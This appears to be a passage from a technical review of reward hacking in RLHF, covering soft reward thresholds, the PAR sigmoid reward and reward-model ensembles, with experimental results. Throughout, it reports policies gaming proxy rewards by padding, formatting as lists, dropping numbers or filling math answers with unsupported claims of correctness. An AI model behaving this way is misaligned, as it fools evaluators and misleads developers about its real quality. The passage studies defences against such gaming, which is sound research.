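The researchers tested their method on models with fixed parameters, using a reward to steer the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). They used two existing steering methods. Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (ARGS) applies the reward model to the text so far plus each candidate token. Controlled decoding trains a small network to predict the finished response's reward.

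A smooth curve, B × σ(α(u − m)), replaced the hard threshold. Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and α sets the curve's steepness. A hard threshold gives many different responses the same reward, and a tiny change in the score can move a response across it. With a large B, making the curve too steep lowered the average reward.

The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues for training helpful and harmless assistants, and SHP, a set of Reddit questions. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The baselines were the unshaped reward and two simple ways of rescaling it. One maps the lowest and highest of ten sampled scores to 0 and B, and the other subtracts the samples' mean and divides by their standard deviation.

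| Setting | Unshaped reward | Better of the two rescaled rewards | Soft threshold | Judged at least as good as unshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
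| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The first three columns of numbers show the average score from the reward model that also guided the responses. The soft threshold scored highest in every setting, but reward hacking could also raise this proxy reward. Controlled decoding is missing for Llama because it didn't improve on the plain model even with the unshaped reward.

As a check, GPT-4 compared the responses on 300 prompts per setting. On average, it rated the soft threshold's response at least as good as the unshaped reward's in 66.83% of cases, the minimum-maximum rescaling's in 69.6% and the standardized reward's in 66.65%. These rates count ties as successes, so a rate above 50% doesn't show that the soft threshold won more often than it lost. For example, a method that won 27% of comparisons, tied 40% and lost 33% would score 67%.

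A more informative test used one reward model to guide the responses and another to score them. The soft threshold scored higher than the unshaped reward in all three combinations that the researchers tried. In one, it scored 3.40 against 3.20. In another, where the two models ranked 40% of response pairs differently, the gain was only 0.06. The method also remained effective when the researchers added random noise to the reward, but independent noise is a mild test because it doesn't give the policy a consistent error to exploit.

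The experiments also depart from the theorem. When computing the threshold, the researchers capped the weight exp(B/β) at 2 for numerical stability. In one setting they used B = 10 and β = 2, for which the formula gives about 148, although they also lowered B on prompts where the sampled scores were close together. A smaller weight moves the threshold closer to the reference policy's average score. Even so, the threshold's exact position seems to matter. On SHP with Qwen, their threshold gave scores of 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with controlled decoding, compared with 3.30 and 3.18 for a threshold at the plain average of the samples.

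The most direct evidence on reward hacking comes from a separate experiment with simple caps on the reward for each token. The researchers steered Qwen with ARGS at four strengths, from 1/β = 0.5 to 1/β = 2, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the unsteered model's. Without a cap, proxy scores rose as the strength increased, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40%. Caps of 5 and 2 lowered the proxy score and raised that share at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, no reward hacking appeared even at high strength.

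The paper also proves a limit on how far a bounded reward can move the policy, but the limit is very loose for token-by-token steering because the reward is capped separately for each token. It allows a KL divergence of up to B/β times the number of tokens. For a 128-token response with B = 10 and β = 2, that is 640 nats, compared with about 4.5 nats for picking the best of 256 responses.

### Sigmoid rewards in training

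The paper takes its case for bounded rewards from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, who studied policies in training. They recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their version, Preference as Reward (PAR), is

σ(r(y) − r(reference response)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reward is the probability that people would prefer the new response to one from the reference policy, so no response can earn more than 1. A good response that scores 3 points above the reference response already earns 0.95, and an exploit that scores 10 points above it earns less than 0.05 more.

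Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This reinforcement learning algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. A different language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with an adjustment for length, the policies won the following shares of comparisons after one pass through the data:

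| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% |
| Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Training on the unshaped reward made the model incoherent. For example, when a user asked for presentation slides about chips in aerospace, the model produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic-sounding words.

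A ceiling on the reward does not always help. The clipped reward's ceiling did not, probably because it followed the running mean and so could rise along with the policy's scores. When training continued for a second pass, the win rate of the minimum-maximum rescaling also declined, while PAR's stayed high.

Fixed ceilings did better than the moving one. Lowering the maximum reward reduced the proxy score and improved the win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, so a stronger penalty may provide some of the benefit of a ceiling. PAR also shrinks the gaps between scores by at least a factor of four, because the sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. The methods in the main comparison all used the same KL coefficient, 0.005, so part of PAR's advantage could come from weaker optimization.

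The limit on odds can't explain PAR's success. With a maximum reward of 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.005, the policy could still multiply the odds of one response against another by exp(200), so the limit has no practical effect. PAR could also end in reward hacking if training ran to the optimum, so its benefit must come from what happens during training.

Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards destabilize the critic's predictions, which leads to overly aggressive policy updates. They also found that the reward model's predicted preferences tracked the judge's verdicts only up to a probability of about 0.8. The sigmoid flattens above that point, so the policy gains less from moving into the range where the scores are unreliable.

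Results with other models and algorithms fit this explanation. Under PPO, the larger Gemma2-9B's win rate eventually fell to zero with the unshaped reward, while PAR kept training stable. The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic and already standardizes the rewards. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO was stable with both rewards, and the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% versus 81% for PAR.

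To check the automated judging, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons between PAR policies and the original model. One preferred the PAR policy in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from the language model that judged this part of the study.

PAR barely improved the best policy reached during training. Its main advantage was that the policy stayed good for longer, so a developer did not have to time the stop as precisely. In these experiments, the training reward levelled off while the policy was still good, which gave a usable signal for stopping.

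A ceiling also leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. The method in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) instead selects responses for experts to label, so that developers can correct the scores before training.

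## Scoring with the minimum or a discounted mean of five reward models

A ceiling limits all high scores, including accurate ones. To lower only the inflated scores, a developer needs some sign of which ones they are, and disagreement between reward models may provide it. Several models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores to familiar kinds of response, but an exploit that inflates one model's score may not inflate the others'.

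Coste and colleagues tested this idea in what they called the first study of using reward-model ensembles to defend against overoptimization in language models. They combined the models' scores in three ways, two of them deliberately pessimistic.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to rₖ. The three rules turn these into a single reward R:

- mean optimization: R = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k;
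- worst-case optimization (WCO): R = min(r₁, …, rₖ);
- uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): R = mean − λ × variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the k scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. Here is how the rules treat an exploit and an honest response, with five reward models and λ = 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | WCO | UWO |
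|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, −0.5 | 1.46 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Honest | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

Four of the five models overrate the exploit, so it has the higher mean. WCO uses only the lowest score each response receives, so the fifth model's low score for the exploit puts the honest response first. UWO also ranks the honest response first, as it would for any λ above about 0.27.

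WCO and UWO lower the exploit's score by far more than the honest response's, so neither choosing between the models at random nor changing β could reproduce their effect at the optimum under a KL penalty.

WCO has no setting to tune. If at least one model doesn't overestimate a response, the minimum doesn't either, so a bad response can't earn a high reward. But this assumes that the models' scores are comparable. Training on preference pairs fixes only the gaps between scores, so one model could score every response to some prompt 3 points lower than the others do. That model would then supply the minimum almost every time, and the ensemble would in effect act as a single model. The mean avoids this problem because the offset lowers every response's mean equally. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that putting all the models on a common scale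 overall doesn't necessarily remove their offsets on particular prompts.

### The experiment

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' method. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The preference data covered about 46,000 instructions. They also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between human raters.

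The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers trained each one on all the data because reward models trained on less of it do worse.

They then optimized against each reward using best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, and took roughly 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. PPO training usually ran for 3,000 steps.

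### Results with best-of-n sampling

With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three ensemble rules ended with a gold score about 30% higher than the single-model average when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did overoptimize with noisy labels.

A percentage gain in gold score depends on where the scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. The next table shows how often the ensemble's answer got a higher gold score than a single model's answer to the same prompt, with 25% label noise:

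| Optimization | Size of each reward model | Mean | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain thus corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, most of the benefit comes from using several models, since their plain mean does nearly as well as UWO. WCO performs about the same, at 58.3% with the 44-million-parameter models. Under PPO, however, UWO beats the mean by 7 or 8 points. PPO moves the policy much further from where it started, which may give it more chances to produce responses that only some of the models score too highly.

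### Results with PPO

Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2. This penalty, 20 times stronger, left the policy less free to move towards better responses, and it improved much less.

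The ensembles stayed stable when training ran longer, to 10,000 steps, and they kept their advantage when 35% of the labels were wrong. They also helped when the reward models were larger or had more data. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked.

A policy that maximizes the mean seems to drift towards responses on which the models disagree, which may explain why the penalty on disagreement helps. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew during training to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy maximized the mean, but rose by only about 20% under UWO, even with λ as low as 0.1.

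In sample answers to one question, the pessimistic rules reduced padding but did not make the answer more accurate. Asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then said repeatedly that it was a major hub. The policies trained with WCO and UWO repeated themselves less, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown.

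### Known routes and random seeds

WCO resembles the rule from Hardt and colleagues that accepts only people who pass every threshold. Each threshold in that rule guards a known route, but the reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles aren't matched to particular routes, so whether any of them gives a certain exploit a low score depends on their random seeds.

The seed does matter, though. When the researchers optimized against each 44-million-parameter model separately, some led to overoptimization and others didn't. Performance on held-out comparisons didn't predict which would fail. The model with the worst validation loss was robust, while some with better losses led to overoptimization. A developer who can't tell in advance which of her reward models is robust has good reason to use all of them.

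But changing the seed varies only the errors that depend on the seed. If every member overrates long answers because the training data favoured them, the minimum will overrate them too. Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement between the members cannot reveal an error they all share. A closer counterpart to Jury's rule would include a separate reward model for each known exploit, for instance a model that ignores length.

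### The cost of excessive caution

Coste and colleagues warn that WCO can lower performance because it is so conservative. Suppose a third response, better than the honest one above but less like the training data, scores 2.2, 2.0, 2.4, 2.1 and 0.9. WCO ranks it below the honest response because its minimum is 0.9 and the honest response's is 1.1. UWO with λ = 0.5 gives it 1.78 and ranks it first.

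How pessimistic should the rule be, then? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who tries to lower the average score by giving some members more weight than others, and who pays a KL penalty with coefficient b for departing from equal weights. The adversary's best choice yields the reward

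R = −b log[(exp(−r₁/b) + … + exp(−rₖ/b)) / k].

When b is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the weights, and R is the mean. When b is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and R is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, R equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, which is UWO with λ = 1/(2b).

Scores from a real ensemble need not be normally distributed, and UWO can then be too harsh. For the exploit in the first example, the two formulas give:

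| b | Matching λ | Exact formula | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.34 | −3.39 |

In the last row, UWO scores the exploit far below −0.5, the lowest score from any of the five models, so no weighted average of their scores could be that low. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% of the true value.

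They suggest setting b to β, the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, by default, though they note that the two can differ. With the coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 in those experiments, and the exact formula would give almost the same score as the minimum. Since λ = 0.5 worked well, the default looks too pessimistic for that setting, or else the variance between seeds is a poor measure of how wrong the models are.

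Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that optimizing only for the worst case tends to produce mediocre results everywhere. They gave a reward model five heads (separate final layers), each of which also estimated its own uncertainty. The reward was a weighted average of the lowest score and the score from the most confident head. After 800 steps of PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, giving the most confident head a weight of 0.4 produced average accuracy across benchmarks 2.42% higher than using that head alone, and a weight of 0.6 produced accuracy 2.03% higher. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they measure how well the model kept its abilities rather than whether people preferred its answers.

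They also compared rewarding the minimum of the five scores with rewarding the maximum. The minimum led to better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks, although progress on some was slower at first. Yan and colleagues suggest that underrating a response usually does less harm than overrating one, because most prompts have many good answers and a policy that misses one can still find another.

In strategic classification, when Jury turns away a qualified applicant, accepting someone else doesn't make up for it, but it's fine for a developer to reject some good responses as long as the policy still learns to give others. Caution does real harm when the best responses are unusual, because the reward models are most likely to disagree about those.

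Part of the minimum's benefit may also come from weaker optimization. In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced all the scores with random numbers. Performance declined most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of several random rewards, and least with a constant reward. The minimum of five independent draws from a normal distribution varies only about two thirds as much as a single draw, so it changes the policy less. But the mean of five draws varies even less, so weaker optimization can't explain an advantage of the minimum over the mean.

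### When the mean is enough

The formula from Hahami and colleagues implies that, if b is tied to β, the choice of rule should matter little under a strong KL penalty. Results in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which compares the mean of an ensemble with the mean minus the standard deviation, fit this prediction. With the smallest reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.025, the final reward was 0.04 for the mean and 0.24 for the discounted mean. At a coefficient of 0.1, the mean did slightly better, with 1.50 against 1.43, so raising the coefficient helped these models far more than changing the rule did. For the larger reward models, the mean was slightly ahead even at 0.025.

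Coste and colleagues collected all their preference data before training the policy, but developers often collect more comparisons afterwards, using the new policy's responses, and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times with the same gold model and a smaller policy. Their ensemble combined the reward models from successive rounds, so its members differed in their training data as well as their seeds. Its mean did little better than the latest reward model alone, and training one new model on the data from all the rounds worked best. Both the mean and the minimum did considerably better when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, and by the fourth round they came close to the single model trained on all the data.

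### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need five times the memory of one, which is a serious obstacle when each has billions of parameters. Sharing most of the network among them reduces the memory needed. If the main network has M parameters and each final layer, or head, has L, k separate models need k(M + L) parameters, whereas one network with k heads needs M + kL. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, each extra head adds about 4,000 parameters.

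*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on a shared network with three separate reward models, using the minimum score for both ensembles. The policy and the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the two ensembles achieved similar gold rewards, while with a single reward model the gold reward rose and then fell, as usual. The shared model also trained faster, with one pass through the data instead of three. However, all its heads use the same internal representation of a response, so if the shared network represents an exploit as a good answer, every head will score it as one.

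Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gives each member a little more independence. It keeps the main network's weights fixed and adds to them the product of two small trainable matrices. With A parameters in each adapter, an ensemble needs M + kL + kA parameters. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built three-member ensembles from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They first had to train the whole network on part of the preference data, because adapters alone did not turn a text generator into a good reward model.

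Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers with a fixed baseline and found that every kind of ensemble beat a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the LoRA ensemble did as well as three separate models. Under PPO, where they could not run three separate models, it did better than shared heads. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, it averaged 4.35 against 4.20, a difference no larger than the uncertainty in the results. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean made no significant difference. But they sampled at most 200 responses per prompt in best-of-n, so their policies had less opportunity to exploit the mean than those in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

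Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that the members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too similar. Their disagreement rose sharply as soon as the policy began to change, which made it hard to distinguish good new responses from those of an overoptimized policy. The team therefore added a term to the training objective that encourages the members' matrices to point in different directions. Disagreement then rose gradually with the KL divergence. The five-member ensemble required training only 4.53% of the parameters of a 350-million-parameter reward model, or 1.25% of a 7-billion-parameter one.

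On a summarization task, a policy that maximized the mean of even the more diverse ensemble still overoptimized substantially. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean eliminated the decline in gold reward and also lowered the proxy reward. Zhai and colleagues suggest that this penalty discourages unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad, and acknowledge that it may be too conservative about high-quality responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

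## Errors that all the reward models in an ensemble share

Penalizing disagreement between reward models only helps if they disagree about the exploit. In the example with five reward models, four overrated the exploit and the fifth gave it a low score. That was enough for WCO, which uses the lowest score, and UWO, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Now suppose that the fifth model overrates it too:

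| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 1.92 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.91 |
| Honest | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

The exploit's lowest score is above the honest response's highest, so any rule that stays within the range of the five scores will rank the exploit first. UWO can go below that range, but to rank the honest response first here it would need a λ above 75, which is 150 times the value that worked for Coste and colleagues. With that λ, the good but unusual response that one model scored 0.9 and the others scored 2.0 to 2.4 would score about −19.

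Afrin and Shihab's proof about shared errors relies on the fact that if you raise a response's true quality by some amount and lower every model's error by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. The five models could therefore have given exactly the same scores to a response that really was better. A developer needs information from outside the ensemble to tell whether the response is better or the models share an error.

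How often this happens depends on what the reward models have in common.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

All the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, researchers at Google tested whether it helps to vary the pretraining as well. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different random seed, which determined the model's initial parameters and which part of the training text it saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

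A pretraining ensemble combines one reward model from each of the five pretraining runs, while a fine-tuning ensemble combines five reward models from the same pretraining run.

The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, writing helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing news summaries supported by the source article. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human comparisons, which came from Stiennon and colleagues for the Reddit posts. For the news summaries, they learned from labels on individual examples.

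The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones predicted the human choice between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which of 64 summaries was best. Two models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs.

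The models also gave the winning summary different scores. The model that chose it scored it 2.21 points higher than a typical summary, compared with 1.96 points for other models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 for models from different runs. If the last figure is the most trustworthy, the other models from the same run corrected only about half of the first model's overestimate.

As the policy trained against one reward model with reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of its summaries diverged further, especially between models from different pretraining runs and when the KL penalty was weak.

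### Putting the scores on a common scale

The minimum and the median can both mislead if the reward models have different offsets on a prompt.

Suppose that two of three reward models score response A well above response B, one giving them 1.0 and 0.0 and the other 0.8 and 0.2. The third model scores everything low and puts B slightly ahead, giving A −3.5 and B −3.0. The minimum then favours B, because the third model's score is the lowest for both responses and the other two models' scores have no effect.

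The Google researchers dealt with this by adding a term to the training loss. For each comparison, the loss becomes

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + η × [r(winner) + r(loser)]²,

with η = 0.01. The first term is the usual one. The second is smallest when the two scores lie at equal distances on either side of zero. For example, a pair scored 5 and 4 adds 0.81 to the loss, whereas the same pair scored 0.5 and −0.5 adds nothing.

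If we centre each model's two scores on zero, A's lowest score is −0.25 and B's is −0.5, so the minimum now ranks A above B, as two of the three models do. The reward models for news summaries didn't need this correction, because labels on individual examples already fix the scale.

### What different pretraining adds

To evaluate the results, the researchers fine-tuned a still larger T5 model on the same preference data. The next table shows how often it scored the selected response above one from the initial policy, using reward models with 3 billion parameters:

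| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Every ensemble beat the single models. Ensembles whose models differed in pretraining did better than those whose models differed only in fine-tuning, whichever rule combined the scores. On the summaries, this difference mattered more than the choice of rule, since even taking the minimum score in a pretraining ensemble worked better than taking the mean in a fine-tuning ensemble. The choice of rule mattered more in dialogue.

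The minimum did worse than the mean in all four comparisons, and the researchers judged it inferior overall to the other rules they tried. It was slightly ahead only with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, where a pretraining ensemble using the minimum won 72.7% of comparisons and one using the mean won 72.1%. The researchers suggest that the reward models' scores vary more in this setting, which would make caution more useful.

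Reinforcement learning moves the policy further, and there the pretraining seed sometimes made a much larger difference. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, the final rewards according to the larger T5 model were:

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
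| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |

At a coefficient of 0.1, the policy stays so close to its starting point that the choice of reward hardly matters. The pretraining ensemble did best at 0.05, where the single reward model had already lost much of its gain. The more varied ensemble let the policy move further before the reward became unreliable. But with the largest reward models on Reddit summaries and a coefficient of 0.01, the two kinds of ensemble did equally well, both finishing at about 2.4, compared with 1.7 for a single model.

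These figures may be too favourable, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and could share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the responses. Its ratings also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

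### The exploits that survived

The researchers then looked at how the responses themselves had changed. They found five changes that ensembling failed to prevent, even with a separate pretraining run for every member:

- In dialogue, the share of replies formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- They also copied more, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post doubled in length.
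- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers.

In each case, the policy trained on the ensemble's mean changed in much the same way as policies trained on its individual members.

Some of these habits have an obvious source. People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training amplified this until the summaries were far longer than the ones people had seen. A short news summary with few figures makes fewer claims that the article could contradict, so every reward model for factual accuracy could favour it. That may also be why ensembles helped little on this task and different pretraining made almost no difference.

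The lists are harder to explain. They were about as common in the replies people preferred as in those they rejected, so a developer who counted lists in the preference data would have had no warning.

To explain why the reward models agreed about such responses, the researchers point to earlier work, which found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy in training can move to responses where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence. The researchers recommend methods that explicitly account for how far a response is from the preference data.

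### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

The Google researchers obtained worse results than Coste and colleagues, even with more diverse ensembles. Several differences between the experiments help to explain this.

The most important shared errors probably come from the source of the preferences. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model labelled the training data and also judged the final responses. If that model overrated long answers, the proxy reward models would learn the same error, the policy would exploit it, and the gold reward would count the result as an improvement. The label noise they added was random, so it didn't favour any particular kind of response. Human raters can consistently err in the same direction, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn those errors.

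The Google researchers also had more ways to notice a problem, because they used a second judge with different training and measured features such as length and formatting directly.

The two teams also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold reward during a training run. The Google researchers trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient, roughly to convergence. They point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its current KL divergence, so a curve traced during training can understate how far a policy can exploit its reward.

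The findings on the minimum conflict less than they appear to. Many of Coste and colleagues' experiments used very small reward models and noisy labels. Individual reward models are likely to make large errors under those conditions, and a pessimistic rule can reduce them. In the Google experiments, the minimum did well in only one setting, which also used the smallest reward models.

### How much a larger ensemble can help

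According to the theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a policy that optimizes the mean of a growing ensemble approaches the one that is best for r̄, the average reward over all possible training runs. This average equals the gold reward if the reward models are right on average, and otherwise it includes their shared bias. Besides independent training runs, the theorem assumes that all the rewards are bounded and that the policy reaches the optimum under the KL penalty. The proof has two steps. The first shows that similar rewards lead to policies of similar quality. For any two rewards r and s, the difference in expected gold reward between the resulting policies is at most

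C × (standard deviation of the gold reward) × (root-mean-square difference between r and s),

where both quantities are computed over responses from the reference policy.

In the second step, r is the mean of n reward models and s is r̄. Because the models are independent, their deviations from r̄ partly cancel. The mean squared difference between r and r̄ is σ²/n, where σ² is the mean squared difference for a single model. The limit on the gap in gold reward therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models.

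Adding reward models to an ensemble does not reduce a bias in r̄ itself, which is consistent with the difference between the two kinds of ensemble. When all the models are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, the fine-tuning runs can be independent of each other, but r̄ includes any errors from the shared pretraining. When the models are also pretrained separately, those errors can average out. Errors from the preference data or from the general design of T5 remain in both cases.

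The theorem is little help in deciding how many reward models are enough in practice, because the constant C can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score and β is the KL coefficient. With B = 2, that is about 55 for β = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁸ for β = 0.1. The actual gap may be far smaller, but the paper reports no experiments with ensembles that would show how small.

Afrin and Shihab give a more practical measure. Suppose that each of J reward models has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

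σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

If the errors of J reward models have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, averaging the models gives the same error variance as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. One ensemble of four real reward models was found to be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an infinitely large ensemble would be equivalent to only about 1.8.

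The true value could be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against a separate reward model, and any noise in that model's scores looks like an error that all the models in the ensemble share. A second reference model with unrelated errors would let them remove this effect, but good reference models are hard to find. The scores of two reference models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

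Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum for 10.8% and the best single model for 7.5%. No other rule was clearly better than the mean, including one that weighted the models based on how their errors were correlated. But only 3% of the sampled answers were correct, so the test could not have detected small differences.

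### Mixing model families

A developer could build the reward models from different language models rather than varying only the seed. This may make their errors more varied, because preference data leave a lot undetermined. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an example in which raters compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers and refusals only with other refusals. The data then don't show how a helpful answer compares with a refusal, so adding any constant to a reward model's scores for all refusals would not increase its training loss.

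The pretrained model seems to fill in some of these gaps. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They had each model score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement more than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models more strongly favoured words about relationships. When one developer used the same preference data to train a reward model from each family, the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love".

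Christian and colleagues found the same tendencies in the original language models' word probabilities. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the model families again differed. An ensemble of five Llama models would therefore probably share a preference that an ensemble of mixed families would at least weaken.

But mixing families doesn't guarantee that the reward will remain reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. With the Qwen model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the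 solutions filled with unsupported claims that the answer had to be correct.

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This average is quite sensitive to a single low score. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 0.1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 18%. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

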